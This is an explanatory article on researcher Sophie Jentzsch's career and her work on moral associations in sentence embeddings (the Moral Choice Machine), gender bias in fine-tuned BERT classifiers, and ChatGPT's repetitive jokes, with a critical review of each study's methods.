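# Sophie Jentzsch: career and research on moral bias, gender bias and humor in language models

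## Who is Sophie Jentzsch, and how did she come to study language models?

Sophie Jentzsch is a researcher at the Institute of Software Technology of the German Aerospace Center (DLR). She studies language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to represent or predict language, and especially the human traits they pick up from that text, such as moral judgments or stereotypes about women. She is probably best known for two papers. In 2019 she was first author of the paper that introduced the Moral Choice Machine, a method for extracting moral associations from text. In 2023 she and the Darmstadt computer scientist Kristian Kersting reported in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* that over 90% of 1,008 jokes generated by OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT were the same 25 jokes. The general press covered the result, for instance Popular Science in *ChatGPT is, scientifically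 speaking, not funny*.

### Education and career

Jentzsch took a bachelor's and a master's degree at the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt), both in a program that combines psychology and computer science. She explains that choice in *One day you end up somewhere you never had in mind*, an undated interview on the website of her employer, DLR. She says psychology plays a part in several areas of computing, such as virtual reality and making software easy to use. She was interested in building intelligent systems, which in her view first requires understanding how human cognition and communication work.

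Jentzsch came to machine learning through her master's thesis, which she wrote in 2018 with the AIML group, Kersting's artificial intelligence and machine learning lab at TU Darmstadt. On her website, she dates her "deep fascination" with the interplay between people and learning systems to that thesis. The paper on the Moral Choice Machine, which Kersting co-wrote, followed in January 2019. It very likely grew out of the thesis, though she does not say so.

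*The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2020), the longer follow-up to that paper, traces the method to psychology. Since 1998, social psychologists have used the Implicit Association Test to measure attitudes that people cannot or will not report. Participants sort words into categories while the experimenter times them. Someone who sorts faster when "male" and "science" share a category than when "female" and "science" do is taken to have a stronger association between the first two. In 2017 the computer scientist Aylin Caliskan and colleagues adapted the test to text, replacing reaction time with a measure of closeness between words. Jentzsch and her co-authors then extended it from single words to whole sentences, work that suited her background in both psychology and computer science.

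Finding an employer worried her more. In the interview she complains that industry gave her combination of subjects limited recognition: many traditional companies wanted either a psychologist or a developer, and she did not want to make that compromise. At job fairs she met DLR scientists, and only then realized how wide a range of research goes on in the aerospace sector. She joined DLR's Intelligent Software Systems group in 2019. During her job interview, she recalls, she had the feeling that DLR was looking for unusual profiles. She also praises the center's graduate program, which offers doctoral students training courses and contact with one another. (An interview that an employer publishes to show off its staff is weak evidence about the employer. Her remarks about the job market have less reason to be flattering.)

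Jentzsch says she planned none of this. She followed the topics that interested her most, then did the same when looking for a job. The interview does not mention language models. She describes her first year as over and the PhD as her next formal goal, so the interview probably dates from early in her time at DLR.

In December 2025, Jentzsch still described herself as a PhD student in the Intelligent Software Systems group. DLR's April 2024 staff page, *Sophie Freya Jentzsch*, lists her in the department for Intelligent and Distributed Systems in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn. The group is presumably part of that department. The institute that houses the department had about 140 employees in seven locations and worked on topics from software engineering to quantum computing (DLR, 2023).

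As of December 2026, there is no public sign that Jentzsch has completed her dissertation or taken a new post, though her personal website may be out of date. No public source seems to name her doctoral supervisor, and her papers with Kersting don't establish who it is.

Jentzsch appears to have made no public statement of her own on AI risk or regulation. The closest is the opening of *The Moral Choice Machine*, where she and four co-authors write that letting machines choose whether to kill humans would be devastating for peace and security.

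### Co-authors and publications

Five of Jentzsch's twelve papers come from the Darmstadt collaboration. Kersting heads the machine learning group at TU Darmstadt and spoke in that role at an August 2026 press briefing, documented in Science Media Center Germany's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026). Constantin Rothkopf is a cognitive scientist at the university's Institute of Psychology. Patrick Schramowski, a computer scientist in Kersting's group at the time, was second author of the 2019 paper and first author of its two sequels. Cigdem Turan, then also in computer science at Darmstadt, joined for the sequels and later wrote a study of gender bias with Jentzsch alone.

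The 2020 paper on the Moral Choice Machine ends with a statement of who did what. Rothkopf, Kersting, Schramowski and Jentzsch conceived and designed the study. Turan and Schramowski organized the text collections and retrained the models on them for the paper's historical comparisons, which reach back to books from 1510. Turan, Schramowski and Jentzsch ran the experiments and the statistics and wrote the first draft, and all five worked on the final text. The basic method comes from the 2019 paper, which lists Jentzsch first. In computer science, the first author has usually done the largest share of the work.

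The table below follows dblp's *Sophie F. Jentzsch*, her entry in a bibliography of computer science, as of December 2025. It departs from that entry in one date. dblp has the gender-bias paper only as a preprint from 2023, but Jentzsch and Turan had already published it at a workshop in 2022, as her author page in the ACL Anthology, *Sophie Jentzsch*, confirms. (The Anthology is the main archive of papers in computational linguistics.)

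| Year | Paper | Co-authors | Her place in the author list | Published in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Moral Choices* | Schramowski, Rothkopf, Kersting | 1st of 4 | AI, Ethics, and Society conference |
| 2019 | *Conversational Interfaces for Explainable AI* | Höhn, Hochgeschwender | 1st of 3 | Workshop on explainable agents |
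| 2019 | *Don't Forget Your Roots!* | Hochgeschwender | 1st of 2 | Software engineering workshop |
| 2019 | *BERT has a Moral Compass* | Schramowski, Turan, Rothkopf, Kersting | 3rd of 5 | Preprint |
| 2020 | *The Moral Choice Machine* | Schramowski, Turan, Rothkopf, Kersting | 3rd of 5 | *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* |
| 2021 | *A qualitative study of Machine Learning practices and engineering challenges in Earth Observation* | Hochgeschwender | 1st of 2 | *it – Information Technology* |
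| 2022 | *Gender Bias in BERT* | Turan | 1st of 2 | Workshop on gender bias in language processing |
| 2023 | *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* | Kersting | 1st of 2 | Workshop at the ACL conference, Toronto |
| 2023 | *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* | Theis and four others | 2nd of 6 | Human–computer interaction conference |
| 2024 | *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* | Konen, Hecking and five others | 2nd of 8 | Findings of the EACL conference |
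| 2024 | *AI Assistants for Spaceflight Procedures* | O. Bensch, Hecking and five others | 6th of 8 | Preprint |
| 2025 | *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* | Diallo, Hecking and three others | 3rd of 6 | *IEEE Access* |

The other seven papers come from her work at DLR with colleagues and some outside partners. They cover topics such as explaining a program's decisions to its users and steering the style of generated text. Jentzsch was first author of six of the twelve papers, all six from 2023 or earlier. Since then she has published as a member of larger teams.

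Jentzsch's papers don't divide neatly between Darmstadt and DLR. She was already employed at DLR when most of the Darmstadt papers came out, and DLR's library classifies her and Kersting's study of ChatGPT's jokes as spaceflight research, under technology for space systems.

### Embeddings, cosine similarity and bias

These papers involve two kinds of language model. ChatGPT writes replies to users' requests. Other models mainly turn text into numbers for further processing. They include the Universal Sentence Encoder, which the 2020 version of the Moral Choice Machine uses, and BERT, a family of models that Google released in 2018 and that developers have widely adapted for classifying text. With an open model, a researcher can inspect the numbers directly. Jentzsch and Kersting had no access to ChatGPT's internals, so they could only type in prompts and study the replies.

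An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or sentence. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A neural network adjusts these numbers during training. The Universal Sentence Encoder, for example, is trained partly by predicting the sentences before and after a given sentence. To do this well, it has to give similar numbers to sentences that appear in similar contexts. Each of its embeddings has 512 numbers, and a single number usually has no meaning that a person could name.

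To compare two embeddings, researchers commonly use cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, on a scale from -1 to 1. For embeddings *a* and *b* with only two numbers each, the formula is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

where |*a*|, the length of *a*, is the square root of *a*₁² + *a*₂², and likewise for *b*.

Suppose that "dog" has the invented embedding (3, 4), "puppy" has (4, 3) and "invoice" has (4, -3). Each list has length 5. For "dog" and "puppy", the top of the fraction is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and the bottom is 5×5 = 25, so the similarity is 0.96. For "dog" and "invoice", the top is 3×4 - 4×3 = 0, so the similarity is 0, which means the two lists are at a right angle. A list of (-3, -4), which points in the opposite direction from "dog", would score -1. Doubling "dog" to (6, 8) changes none of these results, because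 similarity depends only on direction. The calculation is the same with 512 numbers, but the sum is longer.

A high score means that two texts are used in similar ways, but they may not mean the same thing. "Hot" and "cold" are opposites, yet their embeddings are often close together because the words appear in similar sentences.

In this field, bias means a measurable lean in a model's associations or outputs. If the embedding of "nurse" has a similarity of 0.5 to "she" and 0.4 to "he" (again invented figures), "nurse" leans toward "she" by 0.1.

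In everyday speech a bias is a fault, but in the technical sense it can be harmless. The original Implicit Association Test found that people prefer flowers to insects, and also that they prefer one ethnic group to another. Jentzsch and her co-authors use the word in both ways. They call gender stereotypes about occupations "malicious" biases, but they also speak of the "moral bias" of an action, where a strongly negative value for killing people is desirable. As future work, Schramowski and colleagues suggest altering embeddings to remove the link between "nurse" and "female" while keeping the bias against killing people. Both biases are calculated by the same kind of subtraction, so someone has to decide beforehand which to keep.

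## How does the Moral Choice Machine work, and what did it show?

The Moral Choice Machine (MCM) gives a moral bias score to an action, such as "murder people". A higher score means the action is more acceptable. Jentzsch and her co-authors took the idea from research on stereotypes.

### Stereotypes in embeddings

Their starting point was *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), which *Science* published in 2017. The three researchers tested word embeddings trained on web text for attitudes that psychologists had measured in people with the Implicit Association Test, such as the preference for flowers over insects. The embeddings contained similar associations. European-American names were also closer to pleasant words than African-American names were, and career words were closer to male names than to female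 ones.

In *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a Princeton CITP blog post about the draft, Narayanan reports that the team replicated every result it tested. He also argues against removing such biases from embeddings, because algorithms have no good way to distinguish a prejudice from a fact or a harmless preference. He would rather control how a system acts on what it has learned. By contrast, the Darmstadt group later proposed removing the link between "nurse" and "female".

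Their measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), relies on cosine similarity. For a word *w* and two sets of words *A* and *B*, its basic score is

s(*w*, *A*, *B*) = average cos(*w*, *a*) over all *a* in *A* - average cos(*w*, *b*) over all *b* in *B*

If *A* contains pleasant words and *B* unpleasant ones, "smile" scores 0.116 because its average similarity to the pleasant words is that much higher than to the unpleasant ones. The full test also compares two groups of words, such as flowers and insects, but Jentzsch and her colleagues needed only the score for single words.

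### The method of 2019

Caliskan and her co-authors had shown that text carries prejudices. The 2019 version of *The Moral Choice Machine* examines whether text also carries social norms, such as the rule against murder. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the verbs. The authors took word embeddings trained on Google News and found about 20,000 verbs in them. They scored each verb by WEAT against lists of positive and negative words from earlier psychological studies. They kept the 50 highest-scoring verbs as "Dos" (love, thank, brunch) and the 50 lowest as "Don'ts" (murder, slander, miscount).
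2. Turn each verb into questions. There are ten templates, among them "Should I …?", "Is it okay to …?", "Is it polite to …?" and "Is it exemplary to …?". Each comes with a yes-answer and a no-answer, such as "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not".
3. Compare the answers. The Universal Sentence Encoder turns the question and both answers into embeddings. With *q* for the question, *a* for the yes-answer and *b* for the no-answer, the score is bias(*q*, *a*, *b*) = cos(*a*, *q*) - cos(*b*, *q*).
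4. Combine the ten results into one moral bias score, so that the wording of a single question doesn't decide the outcome.

Suppose "Should I murder?" has a similarity of 0.50 to the yes-answer and 0.56 to the no-answer (invented figures). The score for that template is -0.06, so the question lies closer to "no".

The paper describes the fourth step inconsistently, as adding up the ten results in the abstract and as averaging them in the main text. The published numbers look like sums. *BERT has a Moral Compass* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2019) reports the same scores at a tenth of the size, for example 0.034 instead of 0.348 for "smile". With ten templates, that is the difference between a sum and an average. It doesn't affect any ranking, but it can mislead anyone who compares numbers across the papers.

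The authors first tried the method on gender, with questions like "Was the plumber here today?" and the answers "Yes, he was" and "Yes, she was". It associated receptionists and nurses with women, and plumbers and presidents with men. Some of the top results are weaker evidence of bias, since "waitress" and "hostess" are female by definition.

### What the 2019 scores mean

The Dos had a mean moral bias score of -0.007 and the Don'ts a mean of -0.369. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the variation within each group, gave t = 10.20, far beyond what chance would produce.

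The dividing line between the Dos and Don'ts is near -0.2, though, rather than 0. The Dos have a mean score just below zero, so roughly half of them must have negative scores. The sign of a score is therefore weak evidence of whether the model rates an action as acceptable, and the score has to be compared with those of other actions. The authors don't explain the shift. Perhaps the no-answers are slightly more similar to the questions, whatever the verb.

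The paper's main evidence is a correlation of 0.73 between the moral bias scores and the WEAT scores of the 100 verbs. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfect line, and 0 that they are unrelated.) The authors call this comparably strong. But most of it follows from the t-test. If every Do counts as 1 and every Don't as 0, the correlation between group and moral bias score is

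r = t / √(t² + *n* - 2) = 10.20 / √(104.04 + 98) ≈ 0.72

where *n* is the number of verbs. Knowing only which group a verb belongs to gives a correlation of 0.72, and knowing its exact WEAT score raises that to 0.73.

This is because Jentzsch and her colleagues kept only the verbs at the two extremes and dropped the thousands in between, so the WEAT scores form two tight clusters, around 0.1 and -0.1. The correlation mostly reflects the gap between the clusters and shows little about how verbs rank within them. The paper prints both scores for the ten Dos with the highest moral bias scores and the ten Don'ts with the lowest. The correlation is about -0.13 within the ten Dos and -0.44 within the ten Don'ts. Among these Dos, "gift" has the highest WEAT score but ties for the lowest moral bias score. Ten words picked for their extreme scores can't settle whether the MCM ranks good actions in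 the same order as WEAT, but they offer no evidence that it does.

The result is still some evidence for the paper's claim that the valuation is in the language and not in one particular model. The two methods use different embeddings, trained on different texts, and both separate "cherish" and "thank" from "poison" and "slander".

The word lists used to select the Dos and Don'ts came from studies of pleasant and unpleasant associations. The positive list includes "vacation" and "rainbow", and the negative one "cancer" and "vomit". As a result, the Dos include "picnic" and "sightsee", which are pleasant but not moral duties, and the Don'ts include "rot" and "suppurate". Seventeen of the 100 verbs, such as "hug" and "murder", also appear in the lists used to select them. As a check, the researchers looked up the verbs in AFINN, a dictionary that rates the emotional tone of words from -5 to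 5. The Dos averaged 1.12 and the Don'ts -0.90, which confirms that the Dos sound nicer than the Don'ts but not that they are morally better.

### BERT, and actions in context

*BERT has a Moral Compass*, a preprint from December 2019, replaced the Universal Sentence Encoder with a version of BERT adapted to whole sentences. The correlation with WEAT rose from 0.73 to 0.88. BERT also separated the Dos from the Don'ts better. On the scale of averages, their means were 0.041 and -0.163, a gap of about three and a half times the standard deviation inside each group, compared with about twice for the older encoder. But the same objection applies, because with these averages and their scatter, group membership alone gives a correlation of about 0.87.

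The preprint also introduced a second way to score actions, using questions but no answers. The authors embedded questions about some 60 actions, from "smile" to "murder", and looked for the direction along which the embeddings differed most. In BERT, friendly actions lay at one end and violent ones at the other. The authors call this the moral direction and score any new phrase by its position along it. "Kill people" scored worst of the phrases they tried. Traveling to Germany scored worse than traveling to North Korea, which they attributed to historical material in Wikipedia.

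Single verbs leave out most of what matters in a moral question, so the 2020 version of *The Moral Choice Machine* adds context. With the original encoder, the ranking for "kill", from most to least acceptable, is "kill time", "kill a killer", "kill mosquitos", plain "kill" and "kill people". Having a gun to hunt animals scores better than having one to kill people, and lying to a stranger scores better than lying to a girlfriend or boyfriend. These results are the best evidence that the method captures more than the tone of a verb.

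The authors then retrained the encoder on separate collections of text to compare the morals of different times and cultures. They used Reuters news from three periods, British Library books going back to 1510, and a combined set of religious texts and the constitutions of 193 countries. Among their findings:

- In the news from 1987 and 1996-97, marrying and becoming a good parent were among the most positive actions. By 2008-09 both had slipped in the ranking, while going to work and to school had risen.
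- The score for eating meat fell over the same three periods.
- The news and the 19th-century books favored trusting friends but not strangers. The religious and constitutional texts favored trusting strangers too.

These shifts are plausible, but the evidence that they reflect changing morals is weak. The researchers adapted an encoder already trained on modern web text instead of training a new one for each period, so every result mixes the old source with the new. The collections also differ enormously in size, with about 107,000 sentences in the 1987 news and about 12 million in the 2008-09 news. Scores changed even for actions that never appear in the source, which the researchers report but leave to future work to explain. A comparison with opinion surveys from the same years would have helped.

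### Moral judgment or word sentiment?

Jentzsch and her co-authors wrote in 2019 that a system which learns enough about language will also acquire the associations "to make human-like 'right' and 'wrong' choices". TU Darmstadt's press release *Artificial Intelligence develops moral compass from human texts* (2019) went further, announcing that machines can learn a moral compass. One of its examples was that a robot should toast bread and not a hamster. That result comes from similarity scores in the paper. For the question "What to put in the toaster?", bread scored 0.62, old pizza 0.49 and "my hamster" 0.39. This order can be explained without a moral view, because people write about toasting bread more often than about toasting hamsters.

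The 2020 paper contains better evidence against the claim than any outside critic has supplied. "Harm people" scores -0.058, on the scale of averages, which makes it one of the worst actions tested. The authors then added friendly adjectives:

| Action | Moral bias score |
|---|---|
| harm people | -0.058 |
| harm good people | -0.035 |
| harm good and nice people | -0.0261 |
| harm good, nice and friendly people | -0.0213 |
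| harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people | 0.0191 |

To a human reader, harming good people is at least as bad as harming people, and probably worse. The last score is slightly above that of "gift", one of the Dos. A method would behave this way if it measured the average tone of the words rather than moral judgment.

The Moral Choice Machine also scores eating animal products worse than killing people and ranks torturing prisoners among the 25 most positive actions in context. It gives negative scores to pursuing the truth and to both eating meat and being a vegetarian. The researchers confirmed that the method has trouble with negation, a known weakness of language models at the time. They concluded that rankings of one action in different contexts seem usable, while rankings of unrelated actions are questionable. As a remedy, they suggested fine-tuning on actions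 that people had rated.

The MCM seems to measure word sentiment plus some knowledge of which words go together. That knowledge explains its result for "kill time", a fixed phrase that people use without any thought of violence. Some of the knowledge is moral, since people do write that murder is wrong, but the method can't separate a norm from wording that merely sounds pleasant. On its project page, also titled *The Moral Choice Machine*, the group concedes that nobody can yet debate a moral dilemma with the machine. The group adds that if a human gave the same answers, one could judge them as more or less moral, which is true, although a human would presumably have reasons for those answers.

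Outside criticism has mostly concerned WEAT. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst pointed out in 2019 that researchers choose the word lists and can therefore pick ones that give the result they want. *A Holistic Indicator of Polarization to Measure Online Sexism* (2024) repeats this objection. It applies less to Jentzsch and her colleagues than to most, because they took their lists from earlier studies. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that WEAT mixes attitudes people state openly with those they hold without saying so, while the Implicit Association Test aims to measure only the unstated ones. This matters less for norms than for prejudice, because people state norms openly all the time.

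### Later work

Neither version of *The Moral Choice Machine* compared its scores with people's judgments. The Darmstadt group made that comparison in a 2022 *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper. Jentzsch is not an author, but the paper builds on her 2019 work and takes its verbs from it. According to the 2021 preprint, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues asked 29 people in Darmstadt and 234 online participants from ten countries questions such as "Should I steal money?" Scores along BERT's moral direction correlated with the first group's answers at 0.78 and with the second group's at 0.79.

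This is much stronger evidence than the correlation with WEAT, because the yardstick is now human opinion. Individual scores can still be far off. All figures in this table run from -1 (unacceptable) to 1 (acceptable):

| Action | BERT | Darmstadt participants | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | -1.0 | -1.0 | -0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping a thief | -0.2 | -0.7 | -0.6 |
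| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | -0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The choice of verbs also matters, as critics of WEAT would expect. When the researchers computed the direction from three random sets of common verbs, the correlation with the Darmstadt answers fell to 0.64, 0.60 and -0.01. A different selection of clear Dos and Don'ts gave nearly the same direction as the original. So the direction is stable if whoever chooses the verbs already knows which actions are right and wrong.

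The group also used BERT's moral direction to reduce toxic text from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that often continues a toxic opening with something worse. They blocked possible next words that would lower the text's moral score below a set threshold. After toxic openings, the probability of at least one toxic continuation over several attempts fell from 87% to 29% with the strictest setting. The researchers were also more careful than the 2019 press release about what the scores mean. They wrote that such models do not indicate what is actually right or wrong and "should not be used to give actual advice".

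Researchers can question chatbots directly instead of analyzing embeddings, and many have given language models questionnaires that psychologists designed for people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the answers are meaningful. Lutz announced in January 2026 that EACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, had accepted the paper. The team gave 17 models three questionnaires, on sexism, racism and morality, and compared the scores with the models' behavior in ordinary tasks. The morality questionnaire measures how strongly someone endorses five values: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. To see how the models acted on moral questions, the researchers asked them for advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor performance to a manager.

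In that comparison, questionnaire scores had at best a weak positive correlation with the models' behavior, and for sexism and racism the correlation was negative. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but wrote reference letters for women that emphasized their warmth. Reversing the order of the answer options also changed many replies. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

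Jung and colleagues suspect that blunt questions trigger a model's safety training while a request for a reference letter does not. The MCM would avoid this problem because it never asks a model to reply. But its scores would need the same comparison with a model's behavior before anyone could use them to predict it.

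## What did she find about gender bias and humor in later models?

The Moral Choice Machine associated nurses with women and presidents with men, but this finding doesn't show whether such associations affect a working product. At the time, developers often built products by fine-tuning a public version of BERT, that is, training it further on data for one task. In *Gender Bias in BERT* (2022), Jentzsch and Turan examined whether the resulting systems treat men and women differently and where any difference comes from.

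### Gender bias in BERT

Their test case was a sentiment classifier, a program that rates how positive a text is, here from 0 to 1. They trained it on 25,000 film reviews from the website IMDB and tested it on another 25,000. They made two versions of each test review, one with all the gendered words on a list turned male and one with them turned female. The bias for that review is

bias = score of the male version - score of the female version

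An invented review might read, "She is wonderful, and her brother is fine too." The male version changes "She" to "He" and keeps the brother, while the female version keeps "She" and changes the brother to a sister. If the classifier scores the male version 0.910 and the female version 0.905, the bias is 0.005, which favors men. Another review might score 0.200 as male and 0.203 as female, for a bias of -0.003. The net bias is the average of the two, 0.001. The absolute bias is the average without the minus sign, 0.004. Jentzsch and Turan report both because biases in opposite directions cancel out in the net figure.

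They used seven public models: DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. There were three word lists, with 5 pairs of pronouns, 17 pairs of mostly family words, and 341 pairs of all kinds. For each list, they either left the training reviews alone, deleted the listed words, or balanced the reviews by including a male and a female version of each. That makes nine conditions per public model and 63 in all. (They call these 63 models, but the unaltered reviews give the same classifier whichever list is used. The appendix reports accuracy for only 49.)

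Of the 63, 57 had a highly significant bias, 41 toward the male versions and 16 toward the female ones. But the biases were tiny, with average absolute values from 0.0016 to 0.0172 among reviews whose score changed. The authors acknowledge that with 25,000 reviews, almost any difference is statistically significant. They worry that a recommendation system might show people fewer films about women, but gaps this small would probably rarely change a verdict on a film.

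These are the results for the longest word list:

| Public model | Parameters (millions) | Absolute bias, reviews unaltered | Net bias, reviews unaltered | Net bias, words deleted | Net bias, reviews balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66 | 0.0047 | 0.0016 | 0.0008 | -0.0003 |
| BERT base | 110 | 0.0056 | 0.0035 | 0.0041 | 0.0005 |
| BERT large | 340 | 0.0082 | 0.0009 | 0.0042 | 0.0015 |
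| RoBERTa base | 125 | 0.0036 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | 0.0000 |
| RoBERTa large | 355 | 0.0044 | 0.0023 | 0.0021 | 0.0018 |
| ALBERT base | 11 | 0.0089 | -0.0023 | 0.0009 | -0.0014 |
| ALBERT large | 17 | 0.0172 | 0.0137 | -0.0032 | 0.0034 |

Within each family, the large version usually has more absolute bias than the base version, and Jentzsch and Turan conclude that larger models tend to encode more gender bias. The pattern doesn't hold across families, since ALBERT has by far the fewest parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and the largest biases.

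They trace the bias to the public models, not the film reviews. If the reviews had caused the classifiers' bias toward men, deleting the gendered words before training should have weakened it, but it mostly didn't. Changing the public model made a much bigger difference.

The balanced reviews complicate this account, because with them the net bias of BERT base and RoBERTa base nearly vanished. All five classifiers with no significant bias were also trained on balanced reviews. This doesn't prove that the reviews caused the bias. A classifier that sees each review in both versions, with the same label, learns directly that gender is irrelevant, which could also remove a bias inherited from the public model. The authors may therefore be right about the origin, but their claim that balancing had no considerable effect is too hasty. ALBERT large also fits their explanation poorly, since deleting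 the words flipped its net bias from male to female, and a bias that came straight from the public model should have kept its direction.

The study did not test how much the scores change when neutral words are swapped, such as "Monday" for "Tuesday", which would have been a useful control. Less accurate classifiers had larger absolute biases (a correlation of -0.48), and those based on ALBERT were mostly the least accurate. Some of the apparent gender bias may therefore come from scores that change a lot whenever any word changes. Some pairs on the long list, such as "guy" and "gal", differ in more than gender. Pronouns avoid that problem and also produced biases, though mostly smaller ones.

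### The 25 jokes

In early 2023 Jentzsch and Kersting studied ChatGPT, which was then a few months old and ran on GPT-3.5. They had noticed that it kept telling the same jokes, which were strikingly good. They suspected it was repeating them from its training data, or even that OpenAI had stored a list of them.

They asked for a joke a thousand times, in ten wordings such as "I would love to hear a joke", and opened a new conversation each time. One wording sometimes produced several jokes at once, so they ended up with 1,008. Removing exact duplicates left 348 responses, and removing opening phrases and formatting differences left 128. They then grouped different wordings of the same pun and found 25 jokes that accounted for over 90% of the total. (The paper gives both 909 and 917 as the number covered, and its own counts for the 25 jokes add up to 920.)

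The most frequent joke, with 140 appearances, was about a scarecrow that won an award for being "outstanding in his field". The next three were about a tomato that turned red because it saw the salad dressing (122), a math book with too many problems (121) and atoms, which scientists don't trust because "they make up everything" (119). These four made up about half of all the jokes. All 25 were existing jokes that the authors could easily find online.

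The authors argue from the uneven counts that ChatGPT wasn't drawing on a stored list, since random picks from 25 jokes would give each about 40 appearances. A better argument is that ChatGPT also altered jokes. About half of the remaining 99 were variations on the 25, and some no longer made sense. In one of the 25, a man puts his money in the freezer because he wants "cold hard cash". In a variant, he puts it in the blender to make time fly, which is the punch line of a joke about a watch.

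When Jentzsch and Kersting asked for jokes on a topic, the model's responses were more original but kept the same question-and-answer form. In one successful joke, a physics student broke up with a lab partner because there was "no chemistry". Another response, about a cat that put its paw in the air to catch a snowflake, was not really a joke.

### Explaining and recognizing jokes

In the next experiment, the researchers asked ChatGPT why each of the 25 jokes was funny. They judged 23 of its explanations valid, including the one for the joke about a bicycle that can't stand up because it is "two-tired". One invalid explanation was for the joke about a chicken that crosses the playground "to get to the other slide". ChatGPT explained it as a pun on playground slides and slides in baseball, and missed the reference to the old joke about a chicken crossing the road.

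ChatGPT also explained jokes that don't work. One of the 1,008 jokes was about a cookie that goes to the gym "to get a-cookie-dized", which ChatGPT explained as a pun on "categorized". The authors take such answers as a sign that it will invent an explanation instead of answering that there is no joke. That is probably true of the version tested, but the question "Can you explain why this joke is funny" was leading because it assumed the joke was funny. The paper also doesn't report how often ChatGPT invented explanations for broken jokes.

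The last experiment tested whether ChatGPT could tell jokes from sentences that only resemble them. Jentzsch and Kersting rewrote the 25 jokes to remove the wordplay, the question-and-answer form or the odd topic (a talking vegetable, say), and asked "What kind of sentence is that". They sorted the replies as follows:

| Version | Samples | Called a joke | Called possibly funny | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
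| Original joke | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| No wordplay | 19 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Wordplay kept, no question and answer | 25 | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| No wordplay, no odd topic | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| No wordplay, no question and answer | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

So the look of a joke was sometimes enough. ChatGPT classified as a joke that the math book was sad "because it was a rainy day". But one such feature alone never misled it, and the authors read this as a sign of "a certain understanding" of humor. (In the last row, most of the odd topics are gone too. The scarecrow, for instance, has become a scientist.)

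The two middle results don't fit that reading well. ChatGPT called 42% of the samples jokes when the pun was removed, and 36% when the pun was kept but the usual form was removed. If it had been responding mainly to the pun, the second figure should be much higher. The wording of the question may partly explain this, since someone may well want to hear "declarative" when asking what kind of sentence "The tomato turned red because it saw the salad dressing" is. Still, the experiment only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that ChatGPT attends to meaning more than to surface features.

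### What the authors concluded

Jentzsch and Kersting concluded that ChatGPT had learned one joke pattern and was not yet "actually funny". They also called it a huge leap from earlier language models and possibly a big leap toward funny machines. They noted that people, too, mostly retell jokes they have heard and rarely invent them on the spot. They thought that whether a machine can understand what it has learned was partly a question for philosophers.

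The headlines left out much of this. In *ChatGPT can only tell 25 jokes* (2023), Business Insider added that it can't come up with new ones, although the paper prints several. The Decoder's *Here are the 25 jokes that ChatGPT tells over and over again* was fairer and included both the praise and the remark about people. Popular Science's headline about ChatGPT being scientifically unfunny went beyond the evidence, because nobody had rated the jokes and the two authors decided for themselves which ones worked.

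The repetition shows that ChatGPT's output was narrow, but not what the model could have produced or whether it understood the jokes. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible replies, and a vague request tends to produce the most likely ones. Each request also came in a new conversation, so ChatGPT had no access to its earlier jokes. A person who told one joke to each of a thousand strangers might also stick to a few favorites, and no one would take that as evidence about the person's sense of humor.

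Good explanations don't settle the question either, because the 25 jokes are all over the internet and explanations of them may be too. A better test would use new jokes. The authors planned to repeat their experiments with GPT-4 and open models, but no such study appears among Jentzsch's publications.

### How funny are newer jokes?

Other researchers soon had people rate machine-written jokes. Gorenz and Schwarz (2024), in *How funny is ChatGPT?*, also used GPT-3.5, but gave it specific tasks, such as naming a little-known room in the White House. They gave the same tasks to 105 people recruited online, and another 200 rated the answers from 0 to 6 without knowing who or what had written them. ChatGPT averaged 2.63 and the human writers 2.20. ChatGPT outscored 63% of the human writers at filling in blanks, 73% at inventing meanings for acronyms and 87% at insults. In a second study, students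 found its satirical headlines at least as funny as those of *The Onion*.

This is strong evidence that GPT-3.5 could do more than recite jokes. However, the standard for comparison was not high, because the human writers were amateurs who earned $2.58 for nine jokes, and both averages are below the middle of the scale.

In *Can AI Make Us Laugh?*, Toplyn and Amir (2025) tested jokes on live audiences and found that those from a program called Witscript drew as much laughter as those of a professional, Joe Toplyn, who also created Witscript. He chose the best of his own jokes and the program's, according to Undark's *AI Can Make You Laugh. But Can It Ever Be Truly Humorous?* (2025). The result therefore applies to a specialized program with an expert editor, not to a chatbot asked for a joke.

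Chatbots without an editor did less well in Japan. Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2026), tested them on *oogiri*, a game in which players give a funny answer to a set topic. On a scale from 0 to 4, human raters gave these averages:

| Source of the answer | Funniness |
|---|---|
| People, most votes on the original website | 2.56 |
| People, average votes | 1.91 |
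| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 |
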